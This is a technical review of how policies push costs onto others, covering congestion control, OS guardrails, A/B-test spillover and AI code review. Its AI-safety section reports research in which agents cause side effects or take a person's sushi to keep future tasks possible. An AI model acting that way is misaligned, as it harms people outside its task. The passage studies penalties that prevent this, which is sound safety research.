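A cap on harm lets a policy pursue its own metric as long as others lose no more than a set amount. Suppose database B scores 40 when policy A is switched off. Without a cap, A would choose a load of 5, which lowers B's score by 20, so the harm is 20/40 = 0.5. If the engineers cap harm at 0.3, B's score may fall by at most 12, and A can raise its load only to 3.

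Setting the right charge requires measuring A's gains and B's losses in the same units. A cap doesn't require this, so engineers can set separate limits for delay and lost data without deciding how much of one is equivalent to how much of the other. But somebody still has to choose the limits, and a cap of 0.3 works well here only because it happens to match the load that maximizes G.

### Harm between internet connections

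Congestion control algorithms set how fast each sender on a network transmits data. Many senders share each link, and one that sends faster can take capacity from the rest. *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to choose the limit on what such an algorithm may do to other senders.

Researchers had usually judged a new algorithm by whether it shared a link fairly with existing ones. A common measure, Jain's Fairness Index, equals 1 when everyone gets the same share. If one of two senders gets 90% of a link and the other gets 10%, the index is 0.61, whichever sender gets the 90%. But which sender gets the 90% matters when deciding whether to deploy the new algorithm, because users of the old one have reason to complain only if they get the 10%. Equal shares also make little sense as a goal for latency, the delay before data arrives, because everyone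 wants it to be as low as possible.

Ware and colleagues proposed measuring harm instead. Let x be a connection's performance when it runs alone and y its performance after a competitor arrives. Harm is then

- (x − y)/x for measures where more is better, such as throughput
- (y − x)/y for measures where less is better, such as latency

In their example, Alice is on a video call when her roommate Charlie starts a large file transfer on the same connection. Her throughput falls from 15 to 10 megabits per second, a harm of 5/15 = 0.33. Her latency rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds, a harm of 10/50 = 0.2. Dividing by the higher latency keeps this harm below 1 however long the delay gets. A doubling of latency counts as 0.5 and a tenfold increase as 0.9.

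Comparing against the old algorithm running alone also avoids blaming a newcomer for limits the old algorithm already had. If a connection never uses more than 10% of a link, a newcomer that takes the other 90% does not harm its throughput.

Their rule for deployment is that a new algorithm is acceptable if it harms existing traffic no more than existing traffic harms itself. Suppose each connection under the existing algorithm keeps exactly k packets waiting in a queue. A new algorithm may then keep up to k packets there. The rule is looser than an older approach that required new algorithms to imitate Reno, long the internet's standard, including its inability to fill very fast links. It is also achievable, since the existing algorithm already meets it.

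Turning the rule into a formula is harder, because harm depends on what the connections carry. For example, under the existing algorithm, a large transfer might take 75% of a link and leave a short one with 25%. If a short transfer under the new algorithm may do only as much harm as a short transfer does now, it can never take more than 25% of the link. If it may do as much harm as the worst existing traffic, then one rare and destructive kind of traffic would allow the new algorithm to do almost any amount of harm.

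Ware and colleagues prefer a "symmetric" version, in which a short transfer may harm the large one as much as either would have harmed the other under the existing algorithm, here up to 0.75. They don't consider this the final answer, and they leave open whether the limit should apply to average or worst-case results and whether anyone should enforce it.

### The bias towards existing users

Ware and colleagues wanted their rule to favour the status quo, so it counts losses to existing users and ignores any gain or harm to the new algorithm. This is reasonable because only the new algorithm's users chose it. But a rule that ignores gains can block a change that would improve the system as a whole.

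Cubic, the algorithm that replaced Reno as the most common on the internet, is a useful test case. Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022), in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*, ran pairs of connections against each other for five minutes over links of 10 to 100 megabits per second with round trips of 10 to 100 milliseconds. On slower links with short round trips, Cubic shared capacity almost equally with Reno. On fast links with long round trips, a Reno connection got less throughput against Cubic than against another Reno connection.

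Read strictly, the rule would have rejected Cubic for use on those fast links, where it was most useful. Cubic spread anyway, and the internet didn't collapse. Ware and colleagues do permit harm "comparable" to existing harm, which might have allowed Cubic, but they don't say how much leeway this gives.

Islam and colleagues treat Cubic's history as a precedent. They reason that a newer algorithm should be safe to deploy if it does no more harm to Cubic than Cubic did to Reno. Google's BBR algorithm failed even this looser test. On the fast links, it was on average 1.6 times more harmful to Cubic than Cubic was to Reno.

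The rule can also allow existing harm to continue. Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* explains that Reno and Cubic keep speeding up until a router's buffer fills and the router drops packets. Everyone who shares the link then waits longer, which is especially bad for games and video calls. Another algorithm that fills buffers would still meet the rule's standard for latency, because it adds no delay for connections that already fill the buffer.

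Standards can drift over time, too. The rule limits the harm a new algorithm does to connections using the old one, but not the harm it does to other connections using the new one. An algorithm could therefore do little harm to Cubic connections but much more to connections running the same algorithm. If it replaced Cubic, that greater harm would become the baseline for the next algorithm. Drift could also raise standards. Copa keeps queues short when it has a link to itself, so if Copa became common, later algorithms would have to keep them short too.

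The limit also applies to each connection separately. Islam and colleagues note that the networking researcher Bob Briscoe objected to judging fairness per connection because a user can take a larger share by opening more connections. A user could get around a per-connection limit on harm in the same way.

Duke and Fairhurst's document describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, reviews new algorithms. Reviewers have to consider whether a proposal could do more harm than standard algorithms, including through delay and packet loss. But the document sets no numerical limit on that harm, and it acknowledges that developers don't wait for approval. Both Cubic and BBR were in wide use before the IETF had fully reviewed them. The first version of BBR caused sustained packet loss when several BBR connections shared a link with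 a small buffer, a problem that later versions fixed.

### Guardrails in operating systems

A test before deployment can miss problems that appear later, when users run different programs or a software update makes a policy's training data out of date. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose checking learned policies while they run. Their guardrails for operating systems have three parts:

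1. A declared property states what must remain true. For example, no task that is ready to run should wait more than 100 milliseconds.
2. A trigger determines when to check the property, either at regular intervals or whenever the system calls a particular function.
3. A corrective action follows if the property fails. The system can log the problem, fall back to the old policy, retrain the learned one, or lower the priority of some tasks or stop them.

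Some properties concern only the policy, such as whether its inputs resemble its training data or whether its outputs are legal. Others concern the behavior of the whole system and can limit the harm a policy does to other parts of it. In the earlier Linux example, where merging duplicate memory pages slowed one virtual machine, engineers could require that merging slow no machine by more than 10%. If merging exceeded that limit, the system would stop merging pages across sockets.

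Saxena and colleagues demonstrated one guardrail on LinnOS, which uses a learned model to predict whether a storage device will respond slowly. If the model predicts a delay, LinnOS sends the request to another copy of the data. A wrong prediction can send a request to a slow device. The guardrail checked once a second whether this happened in more than 5% of cases and, if so, turned the model off. After the guardrail triggered, average delay fell below that of LinnOS without it.

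This shows that a fallback can limit the damage from a failing model, but not that guardrails can protect one party from another, because the property measured how well LinnOS did its own job. The rest of the framework was mostly a proposal. Saxena and colleagues designed a language for writing guardrails and described how software could turn them into monitors inside the operating system, but left open how to make those monitors efficient and how to update them without a restart.

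A guardrail on the whole system may also reveal a problem without identifying its cause. If tasks wait too long because a learned scheduler and a learned cache work badly together, the delay alone doesn't show which one to replace. Guardrails could also conflict, so that fixing one violation causes another and the system switches back and forth. If the system responds to a violation by stopping a low-priority task, it protects some users by moving the cost onto that task's owner.

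### Penalties for side effects

AI safety researchers wanted to protect things that no designer had thought to specify. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists side effects as one of its problems. Telling a robot to carry a box across a room takes one instruction, but telling it everything it shouldn't break on the way could take thousands.

One early approach rewarded an agent for remaining able to return to its starting state. This discourages the agent from breaking a vase it can walk around, but it doesn't help when the task requires an irreversible action. Once an agent has broken an egg to make an omelette, it has already lost the reward for reversibility, so it loses nothing more by setting fire to the kitchen.

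Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead rewarded an agent for keeping later tasks possible. The basic calculation, for an environment without randomness, works as follows:

1. Treat every possible state of the environment as the goal of a future task, with all goals equally likely.
2. For each goal, find the number of steps N that the agent would need to reach it from the current state.
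3. Give the goal a value of γᴺ, where γ is slightly below 1. An unreachable goal is worth 0.
4. Average these values, multiply by a weight β and use the result to calculate an extra reward.

If an agent breaks a vase, every goal that requires an intact vase becomes worth 0. Breaking an egg also rules out some goals, but a kitchen fire rules out many more, so the agent still has a reason to avoid the fire.

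However, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. If a person is about to eat some sushi, any future task involving that sushi will become impossible, so the agent can gain by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues solved this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Let N′ be the number of steps needed to reach the goal if the agent had followed the baseline so far. The value of a goal becomes

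γ^max(N, N′)

If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, N′ is infinite and the goal is worth 0 whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, this removes the agent's incentive to interfere.

The baseline has to start at the right moment. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, the agent receives no penalty for leaving the open door as it is, because doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase. It therefore has no reason to close the door. If the penalty compares the agent's actions with having done nothing since the start, when the door was still shut, the agent does have a reason to close it.

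Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid environments. One had sushi on a conveyor belt, one had a vase in the way, and one was the box task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Two others were versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which boxes blocked the way to coins. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent took the sushi or caused a side effect.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
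|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method with a baseline avoided every side effect, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. The neural network could handle that puzzle but still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward. These results come from toy environments with one agent, so they are weak evidence about larger systems.

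The method also applies a penalty rather than a true cap. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent earn its full reward on the current task, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. The agent therefore protected future tasks only as far as it could while still earning that much reward.

Giving every goal equal weight also means that a change nobody minds can count as much as a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using human feedback to learn which future tasks matter. Checking whether future goals are still reachable would also largely miss temporary losses. If a policy makes warehouse workers wait for an hour but everything then returns to normal, nearly all future goals are still reachable.

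The 2026 results on the box task suggest that side effects are still a problem for newer agents. Choudhury and colleagues found that penalizing them can also discourage useful help. Other researchers have developed path-specific objectives, which leave certain effects out of the reward instead of penalizing them.

### When a cap is better than a charge

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared charges and caps for a planner regulating someone else's activity. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, both work equally well. In the original example, a charge of 4 per unit and a cap of 3 units both lead A to a load of 3, where the system nets 9.

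The charge and the cap give different results when A's circumstances change after the planner has set the rule. Suppose A's queries become more valuable and its metric rises to 12x − x². Under the charge, A moves to a load of 4, the new optimum, and the system nets 48 − 16 − 16 = 16. Under the cap, A has to stay at 3, and the system nets 15. The charge also does better if the queries become less valuable, because A then cuts its load, whereas the cap gives it no reason to. In this example, each unit of load always harms B by 4, so a charge of 4 per unit is right whatever A's queries are worth.

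Now suppose B can handle a load of 2 without loss, but loses 2(x − 2)² at a higher load x. At a load of 3, its marginal loss is still 4, so a charge of 4 and a cap of 3 are again both right for A's original metric. The table shows what the system nets when that metric changes.

| A's metric | Load under charge | Steady harm: charge | Steady harm: cap | Rising harm: charge | Rising harm: cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
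| 8x − x² | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| 10x − x² | 3 | 9 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| 12x − x² | 4 | 16 | 15 | 24 | 25 |

With rising harm, the cap does better than the charge in both directions. When A's metric rises to 12x − x², the best load increases only from 3 to about 3.3, because B's losses grow quickly. The charge lets A increase the load to 4, while the cap keeps it at 3, which is closer to the best load.

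Weitzman derived a formula for the average advantage of a charge over a cap. In terms of this example, it is

σ²(a − h)/(2a²)

Here a is how quickly A's gain from an extra unit of load falls as the load rises, h is how quickly B's loss from an extra unit rises, and σ² is the variance of A's gain from an extra unit. In the table, a is 2, and σ² is 4 if A's metric is equally likely to become 8x − x² or 12x − x². The charge is better by 1 with steady harm, where h is 0, and the cap is better by 1 with rising harm, where h is 4. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), Weitzman found that when several governments each regulate pollution that affects the others, each can use the same comparison of slopes to choose between a charge and a cap, provided their uncertainties are independent.

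The case for a cap is strongest when harm rises suddenly. Weitzman's examples include a river that becomes unfit for swimming once pollution reaches a certain level, and a shortage of specialized ball bearings that leaves the rest of a production line idle. If database B crashed at any load above 3.5, a charge of 4 would work well until A's queries became more valuable and A sent enough of them to crash B.

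Uncertainty about B's losses affects the choice between a charge and a cap only if those losses vary together with A's gains, which they often do. If A gains most from sending queries at busy times, when each extra query also does B the most harm, a charge lets A increase its load at those times, which favours a cap.

A charge compares better with caps when there are many policies. If their needs vary independently, increases in what some send partly offset decreases in what others send, so the total load varies less. A charge also lets the policies with the most to gain send the most, whereas fixed individual caps don't. In the example with rising harm, several smaller policies could replace A, with each one's gain from an extra unit varying as much as A's had. The charge and the caps would then be equally good with two policies, and the charge would be better with three or more. A Lagrange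 multiplier can combine some of these advantages, since it adjusts a single price for all the policies until the total fits a budget.

Weitzman considered only a single price and a single quantity, because more complicated instructions take a lot of work to write and are hard for people to follow. A learned policy doesn't have this difficulty. If engineers know B's whole loss curve, they can subtract 2(x − 2)² from A's reward. When A's metric rises to 12x − x², A chooses a load of about 3.3 and the system nets 25.3, which is more than it nets with either the charge or the cap.

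A cap is therefore most useful when engineers know roughly where serious harm begins but not how the losses grow. It also suits harms that are easier to check than to measure. Weitzman's example is an open-pit mine, where it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground but easy to check whether the owner has installed the required equipment. A charge works only if the policy learns to respond to it, whereas a limiter outside the policy can hold A's load to 3 even if A is badly trained.

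## How displaced costs are measured

To set a charge or a cap, engineers need to know how much database B loses because of policy A. The loss is the gap between B's observed score with A running and the score B would have had without A, which has to be estimated because nobody observes it. Difference rewards need the same kind of estimate. So does a shared reward when people use G to judge a policy, because G can rise in a quiet week whatever the policy does. A team can skip the estimate only if it judges each policy on that policy's own metric.

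The size of the loss depends on what "without A" means. B scores 40 when A is off and 20 when A sends a load of 5. Suppose an older version of A sent a load of 6, which left B with 16. B has lost 20 compared with having no A, but gained 4 compared with having the older version.

### Four baselines

"The situation without the policy" can mean at least four things. The other party may have the resource to itself. The policy may be absent while everyone else stays, which is the inaction baseline. The older policy may run instead. Or everyone may get an equal share, even if no real policy would produce one.

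Tests of Google's BBR algorithm show how much these baselines can differ. In *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, Philip, Seshan and colleagues describe a result that Google reported to the IETF. One BBR connection shared a link with one connection running the older Cubic algorithm. BBR took 40% of the capacity, less than an equal share, and left 60% to Cubic. Other researchers then repeated the test with 16 Cubic connections. BBR still took 40%, so each Cubic connection got less than 4%.

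The table shows the harm to a Cubic connection under each baseline, assuming Cubic connections share capacity equally among themselves. A negative number is a gain.

| Baseline | Harm, 1 Cubic connection | Harm, 16 Cubic connections |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic connection alone on the link | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| BBR connection absent | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Another Cubic connection in place of BBR | −0.20 | 0.36 |
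| Equal share | −0.20 | 0.36 |

With one Cubic connection, BBR is responsible for either a 40% loss or a 20% gain, depending on the baseline. With 16, the loss attributed to BBR under the first baseline comes mostly from crowding by the other 15 Cubic connections. The inaction baseline gives 0.40 in both tests, although few people would object to BBR's behaviour in the test with one Cubic connection.

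The last two rows match only because of the assumption that Cubic shares equally. Suppose a short transfer shares a link with one other transfer, and gets 25% of the link under the older policy and 40% under a new one. The short transfer now gets 60% more of the link than before, but still 20% less than an equal share.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fair share. Under max-min fairness, senders with low demand get all the capacity they need, and the rest divide what remains equally. On a 100-megabit-per-second link, a video that needs 20 megabits per second gets 20, and two file transfers that could each fill the link get 40 each. Supporters of proportional fairness object that this rule considers only one link, while a connection that travels further uses more of the network. Philip and colleagues conclude that engineers can't settle such questions by themselves.

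The older policy is the obvious baseline for deciding whether to ship a replacement, since users will get one or the other. But comparing the two won't show any harm that both cause, such as delay when both fill buffers.

### Harm beyond what sharing requires

Raw harm is hard to compare across settings. If a third connection joins two others on a network link and all three share it equally, each of the first two loses a third of its throughput. If a fourth joins three, each of the three loses a quarter. The newcomer does more harm in the first case, although it takes only its fair share in both.

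Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, a study for the SIGCOMM networking conference, deal with this by subtracting the harm that equal sharing would cause. For n existing connections and m newcomers, their formula amounts to

Relative harm = (x − y)/x − m/(n + m)

Here x is the existing connections' average throughput without the newcomers, and y is their average with them. The first term uses the inaction baseline, and the second adjusts for an equal share. A result of 0 means the newcomers took exactly an equal share. In both BBR tests, raw harm was 0.40, but relative harm is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 with one Cubic connection and 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 with 16.

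Relative harm also shows which side lost, which Jain's Fairness Index doesn't. In two tests, three BBR connections competed with one Cubic connection, and the index was 0.8 both times. On a 100-megabit link with a 320-millisecond round trip, BBR was the victim, and relative harm to Cubic was −0.2. On a 50-megabit link with a 20-millisecond round trip, Cubic was the victim, and relative harm to it was 0.2. If the connections filled both links, Cubic had about 45% of the first and 5% of the second.

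However, relative harm can't exceed n/(n + m), because a connection can't lose more than all of its throughput. A single Cubic connection that loses all its throughput to five newcomers scores only 0.17, while five Cubic connections that lose half their throughput to one newcomer score 0.33. Anyone who ranks settings by relative harm will therefore tend to overlook cases where many newcomers starve a single existing connection.

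Most internet connections are too short to settle into a steady share, so an equal share is a poor baseline for them. Ware and colleagues use the older policy instead, in the spirit of the 2019 harm rule:

Relative harm = harm from the new algorithm's short connections − harm from the old algorithm's short connections

In these tests, one long connection has the link to itself until short ones join it for 10 seconds. The researchers measure the harm over 20 seconds because the long connection may take a while to recover. In one test, three short connections using BBRv1, the first version of BBR, cut the data that a long Cubic connection downloaded by 53%. Three short Cubic connections cut it by 26%. Relative harm subtracts the damage that Cubic would also have done, which is nearly half the total here, and leaves 0.53 − 0.26 = 0.27.

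When measurement starts can matter as much as the baseline. On a 200-megabit link, a Cubic connection competing with two connections running BBRv3, the current version, averaged 22.68 megabits per second over the full three minutes but 4.16 once the connections had settled. Ware and colleagues wrote a program that finds this point by checking when the variation in throughput stops changing. Discarding the first minute gave a similar average here, 4.80, but across 31,984 connections the results of the two methods differed by at least 10% in 17% of cases. The early period still matters to people whose transfers finish within it.

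### Searching for the worst cases

Five numbers describe a setting in these tests: the link's capacity, its delay, the size of its queue and the number of connections on each side. There are far too many combinations to test them all, and developers who test a few common ones may miss the harmful ones. Ware and colleagues built a search tool called HarmGen, which uses a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection:

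1. HarmGen tests 60 random settings. For long connections, each setting takes one run without the newcomers and one with them.
2. It keeps the 30 settings with the highest relative harm and pairs them up.
3. Each pair produces two new settings by blending some of the pair's numbers. HarmGen then changes some of the results at random, so that the search doesn't get stuck in one area.
4. It tests the new settings and repeats the process until it has used up its budget of 300 experiments.

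The researchers tried HarmGen on two older algorithms, Reno and Westwood, because harmful settings for that pair are rare and so hard to find. They compared it with a sweep of 3,500 settings across the whole range. The paper's abstract describes the harm HarmGen found as similar to the sweep's, which is fair for the single worst case. HarmGen nearly matched the sweep's worst case after about 200 experiments and exceeded it with 500. But across the 100 most harmful settings from each method, HarmGen's harm values were a median of 27.9% lower than the sweep's, though a median of 45.4% higher than those from 300 random experiments.

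HarmGen is therefore an efficient way to find out how severe the harm can get. It doesn't measure how often users encounter such conditions, which a regulator or an operator would also want to know.

Ware and colleagues used Mahak, an existing tool that tests a sample of settings and predicts the results for the rest. They compared BBRv1 with BBRv3, which all of Google's sites were using by 2025. On slow links with short delays, where BBRv1 harmed Cubic most, the highest predicted harm was 81% lower with BBRv3. In one test of five Cubic connections against one BBR connection, relative harm fell from 0.68 with BBRv1 to 0.09 with BBRv3.

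The improvement was uneven, and harm stayed about the same on fast links with long delays. Short BBRv3 connections could also keep a long Cubic connection slow well after they had finished, which tests of only long connections would not have shown. Measured by recovery time, four short connections caused a relative harm of 0.75, and BBRv1 caused about as much in the same setting.

Measuring harm requires only a way to run the traffic with and without the new algorithm, so it works for learned policies as well as hand-designed algorithms like Google's BBR. Ware and colleagues cite a study that used harm to evaluate Mutant, a congestion controller that uses reinforcement learning. A policy that keeps learning after deployment would need repeated tests, because the harm it does can change as its behaviour changes.

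### Why an ordinary A/B test misses displaced costs

A company with live customers can't run the same traffic twice, as a lab can, so it usually runs an A/B test. It applies the new policy to a randomly chosen treatment group, keeps the old policy for a control group and compares the two. The control group shows what would have happened without the new policy only if the new policy doesn't affect that group.

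Suppose ten apps share a 100-megabit link that divides its capacity equally among connections. Each app has one connection and gets 10 megabits per second. Engineers want to know whether an app would get more capacity with two connections.

| Apps with two connections | Throughput of each | Throughput of each app with one | Gain in an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – |
| 1 | 18.2 | 9.1 | 100% |
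| 5 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 100% |
| 9 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | – | – |

In the A/B test, a second connection appears to double an app's throughput, whatever the size of the treatment group. But when all ten apps have two connections, each gets 10, the same as when each had one. With five apps in each group, each treated app gained 3.3 and each of the others lost 3.3. The measured effect is the difference between the groups, 6.7, which counts the other apps' loss as part of the gain.

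Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, define the quantities involved. Let T(p) and C(p) be the average results of the treatment and control groups when a fraction p of the apps, users or connections has the new policy. Then

- the A/B test measures T(p) − C(p)
- the spillover on the control group is C(p) − C(0)
- the total effect of full deployment is T(1) − C(0)

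A displaced cost that falls on the control group is a negative spillover. The A/B result can be rewritten as

T(p) − C(p) = [T(p) − C(0)] − [C(p) − C(0)]

so every unit the control group loses adds a unit to the policy's apparent gain. The test can't separate the two because it never observes C(0), the control group's result when nobody has the new policy.

Spang and colleagues ran a lab test with ten apps and found that apps using two connections got twice the throughput of apps using one, however many of the ten used two. Switching all ten apps to two connections didn't raise throughput, but it tripled the percentage of data that the apps had to resend. No single A/B test detected this increase, because treated and untreated apps shared the same congested link and were affected equally.

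They also tested BBR against Cubic with ten connections. Whichever algorithm only one connection used looked much better than the other, but average throughput was identical whether all ten used BBR or all ten used Cubic.

A/B tests can also make a policy that helps others look worse than it is. Pacing sends packets at even intervals instead of in bursts. In the A/B tests, paced connections got 50% less throughput than unpaced ones, with essentially no reduction in resent data. A team that followed the usual practice would have dropped pacing. When every connection used it, throughput was unchanged and connections resent much less data.

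### Two links at Netflix

The same error appeared on a live network. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix capped the data rate of its videos to relieve congestion. Evidence from the wide rollout suggested that the cap worked, but an A/B test suggested that it made matters slightly worse.

Netflix had two very similar links to one internet provider, both congested every evening. Spang and colleagues capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other for five days, covering about 14 million video sessions. When they compared capped and uncapped sessions on the same link, as an A/B test would, the capped sessions had 5% lower throughput on both links. When they compared the mostly capped link with the mostly uncapped one, they found that capping raised throughput by 12%. Uncapped sessions benefited too, with 16% higher throughput when they shared a link with mostly capped traffic.

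Few engineers can copy this experiment, because only two of Netflix's thousands of links were suitable. The experiment also compared nearly full deployment with nearly none, so its estimates of the total effect are approximate. Spang and colleagues point out that the accurate way to measure a policy is to run it on all the traffic, which nobody wants to do with an untested policy.

### Switching whole markets

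Researchers can reduce the problem with cluster randomization, which randomizes groups instead of individuals. If units that compete with each other all get the same policy, fewer of the losses fall on the control group.

*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes on Airbnb, where hosts compete for guests. The trial covered 2.6 million listings over six days in March 2019. The treatment group had higher guest fees than the control group, so the researchers expected it to lose bookings.

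They first sorted the listings into clusters of up to 1,000, using records of which listings people viewed in the same session. They then ran two experiments at the same time. In a randomly chosen quarter of the clusters, they assigned the fees listing by listing. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee.

The listing-by-listing experiment estimated a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing, and the clustered experiment estimated a loss of 0.277. Interference therefore accounted for 19.76% of the first estimate, probably because guests who saw both kinds of listing moved to the cheaper control listings. Each booking that moves this way counts as a loss for the treatment group and a gain for the control group, although total bookings don't change. If the treatment had been a price cut, the same double counting would have made bookings taken from neighbouring listings look like a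 benefit.

Holtz and colleagues treat 19.76% as a lower bound, since guests also compare listings from different clusters. But the figure depends on the analysis. The working paper, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, reported 32.60%.

The working paper also covers a learned policy, the machine-learning model Airbnb uses to suggest prices to hosts. The model is meant to serve each host's own objectives, not those of the market as a whole. An update to the model raised the suggested prices on average. The ordinary experiment found a statistically significant loss of bookings. In the clustered experiment, the estimated loss was smaller and not statistically significant. Interference caused an estimated 54.16% of the apparent effect, but the trial was too small to distinguish this share from zero.

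This imprecision is the main drawback of cluster randomization. In the fee trial, the clustered part contained nearly two million listings, but the researchers had only 5,960 clusters to assign. The clusters also have to group listings that actually compete with each other, because clusters drawn more or less at random would hardly reduce the bias. Holtz and colleagues prove that clustering never makes the bias worse in a simple linear model where a policy affects every treated listing in the same direction and every competitor in the same direction.

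### Switching whole periods

Some systems can't be divided into separate groups. If a ride-hailing company gives a new pricing policy to half the drivers in a city, the policy will also change how the other half behave. The company can instead switch the policy on and off for everyone at random times, which is called a switchback experiment. A two-week trial with one-hour periods gives it 336 periods to compare.

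The difficulty is carryover, where a policy's effects continue after the company has switched it off. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) credits William Cochran with the first formal discussion of this risk, in 1939. Suppose the company switches back to the old policy at noon, but the drivers are still in the wrong neighbourhoods because of the new one. The resulting delays at half past twelve are a cost displaced by the new policy, but they count against the old one, which can make the new policy look better.

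Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that a policy's effects last at most m periods. They then compare periods when the new policy was in place and had been for the previous m periods with periods when the same was true of the old policy. If effects last two hours, the comparison includes an hour only if that hour and the two before it all had the same policy.

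A company that flipped a coin every hour would get three straight hours of the new policy an eighth of the time and three straight hours of the old policy another eighth, so it would have to discard three quarters of its data. Flipping less often keeps more of the data but leaves fewer independent comparisons. Bojinov and colleagues derive the schedule that minimizes the worst-case error and propose extra experiments for estimating m when it is unknown.

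Switchbacks work well for ride-hailing because the effects of a price surge usually fade within an hour or two. Airbnb is a poor fit, since guests may visit the site many times over several weeks before they book. Networks are closer to ride-hailing. Spang and colleagues simulated a switchback experiment with their Netflix data and found that it removed much of the bias of the ordinary A/B test.

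### Measuring the displacement itself

Cluster and switchback experiments estimate the total effect of a policy, in which gains and losses within each group cancel out, so they don't show who lost. A two-stage experiment can show this because it varies both how many people in a market get the treatment and which people get it.

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test whether counselling for young, educated job seekers in France only moved them ahead of others in the queue for the same jobs. They first assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to treat (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then chose at random which of those job seekers would be offered a place. The sample was nearly 30,000 people, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate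 Job Seekers in France*.

After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than others in the same areas. Those others were 2.1 points less likely to have such work than job seekers in areas without the programme. In Spang and colleagues' terms, the first difference is the A/B result and the second is the spillover. An ordinary trial would have reported the first as the programme's benefit. Compared with job seekers in areas without the programme, people offered counselling gained only about 0.4 points, which J-PAL describes as small and insignificant.

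Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive markets, job seekers without the offer did 7.7 points worse than those in areas without the programme. Within a year, people who had received the offer were no longer doing better than their neighbours without it.

Only 35% of the people offered counselling enrolled, so the 2.5-point figure is an average that includes many who never received it. Those who didn't enrol still faced tougher competition from those who did, which helps explain why the average gain was so small.

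An operator with many separate groups of servers could test a learned scheduler in the same way. It would apply the new policy to none of the jobs in some groups, half the jobs in others and all the jobs in the rest. If the untreated jobs ran slower in the half-treated groups than in the untreated groups, the difference would be the displaced cost. The groups would have to be separate enough that jobs in one couldn't slow jobs in another.

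### Costs that escape these designs

Delayed costs are the easiest to miss. The Airbnb trial lasted six days and the Netflix trial five, too short to show whether hosts eventually left or viewers cancelled. The French researchers found different results at eight months and at twelve. A company that tests a new policy every few weeks will rarely wait that long. In a switchback experiment, it would have to keep each policy in place for longer than its effects last.

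Other costs are spread over so many people that the effect on each is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suppose the van-routing policy saves each of 500 drivers an hour a day but delays each of a million commuters by ten seconds a day. The commuters lose about 2,800 hours a day, more than five times what the drivers gain. Because all the commuters share the same roads, the city would have to switch the policy on and off for whole days to detect the delay. If weather and accidents give the average commute a day-to-day standard deviation of 60 seconds, the difference between n days with the policy and n days without it has a standard error of 60√(2/n) seconds. A ten-second delay reaches two standard errors only when n is 288, so the trial would take 576 days.

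Finally, some losses are never recorded. Spang and colleagues define the total effect over the traffic that the experimenter controls, so a company could measure it perfectly and learn nothing about other companies' traffic. Airbnb records bookings but not neighbours' lost sleep. Better randomization can't measure an unrecorded loss, and if recording starts only after the policy is running everywhere, there is no earlier data for comparison.

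## How much cost deployed systems move elsewhere

Wider objectives take work to define and measure, so they are worthwhile only if policies displace substantial costs in practice. Laboratory tests have found some large ones, such as the harm BBR did to Cubic connections and the slowdown from merging memory pages in Linux. But researchers often pick test settings because they expect a conflict there. Evidence about systems in ordinary use comes mostly from company records, surveys and simulations. Only AI-written software and road traffic have enough of this evidence to compare.

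### Code review at one company

AI tools can write code faster than people can check it. At most software companies, a developer submits each change as a pull request (PR), which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the shared code. If a company counts only merged PRs, the author gets the credit, and the time reviewers spend is a displaced cost that the company doesn't measure.

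*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that did this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company used this number to judge people who work with AI tools, not to train the tools, so the study is evidence about which measures to use for evaluation. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

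| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PRs written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| PRs with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
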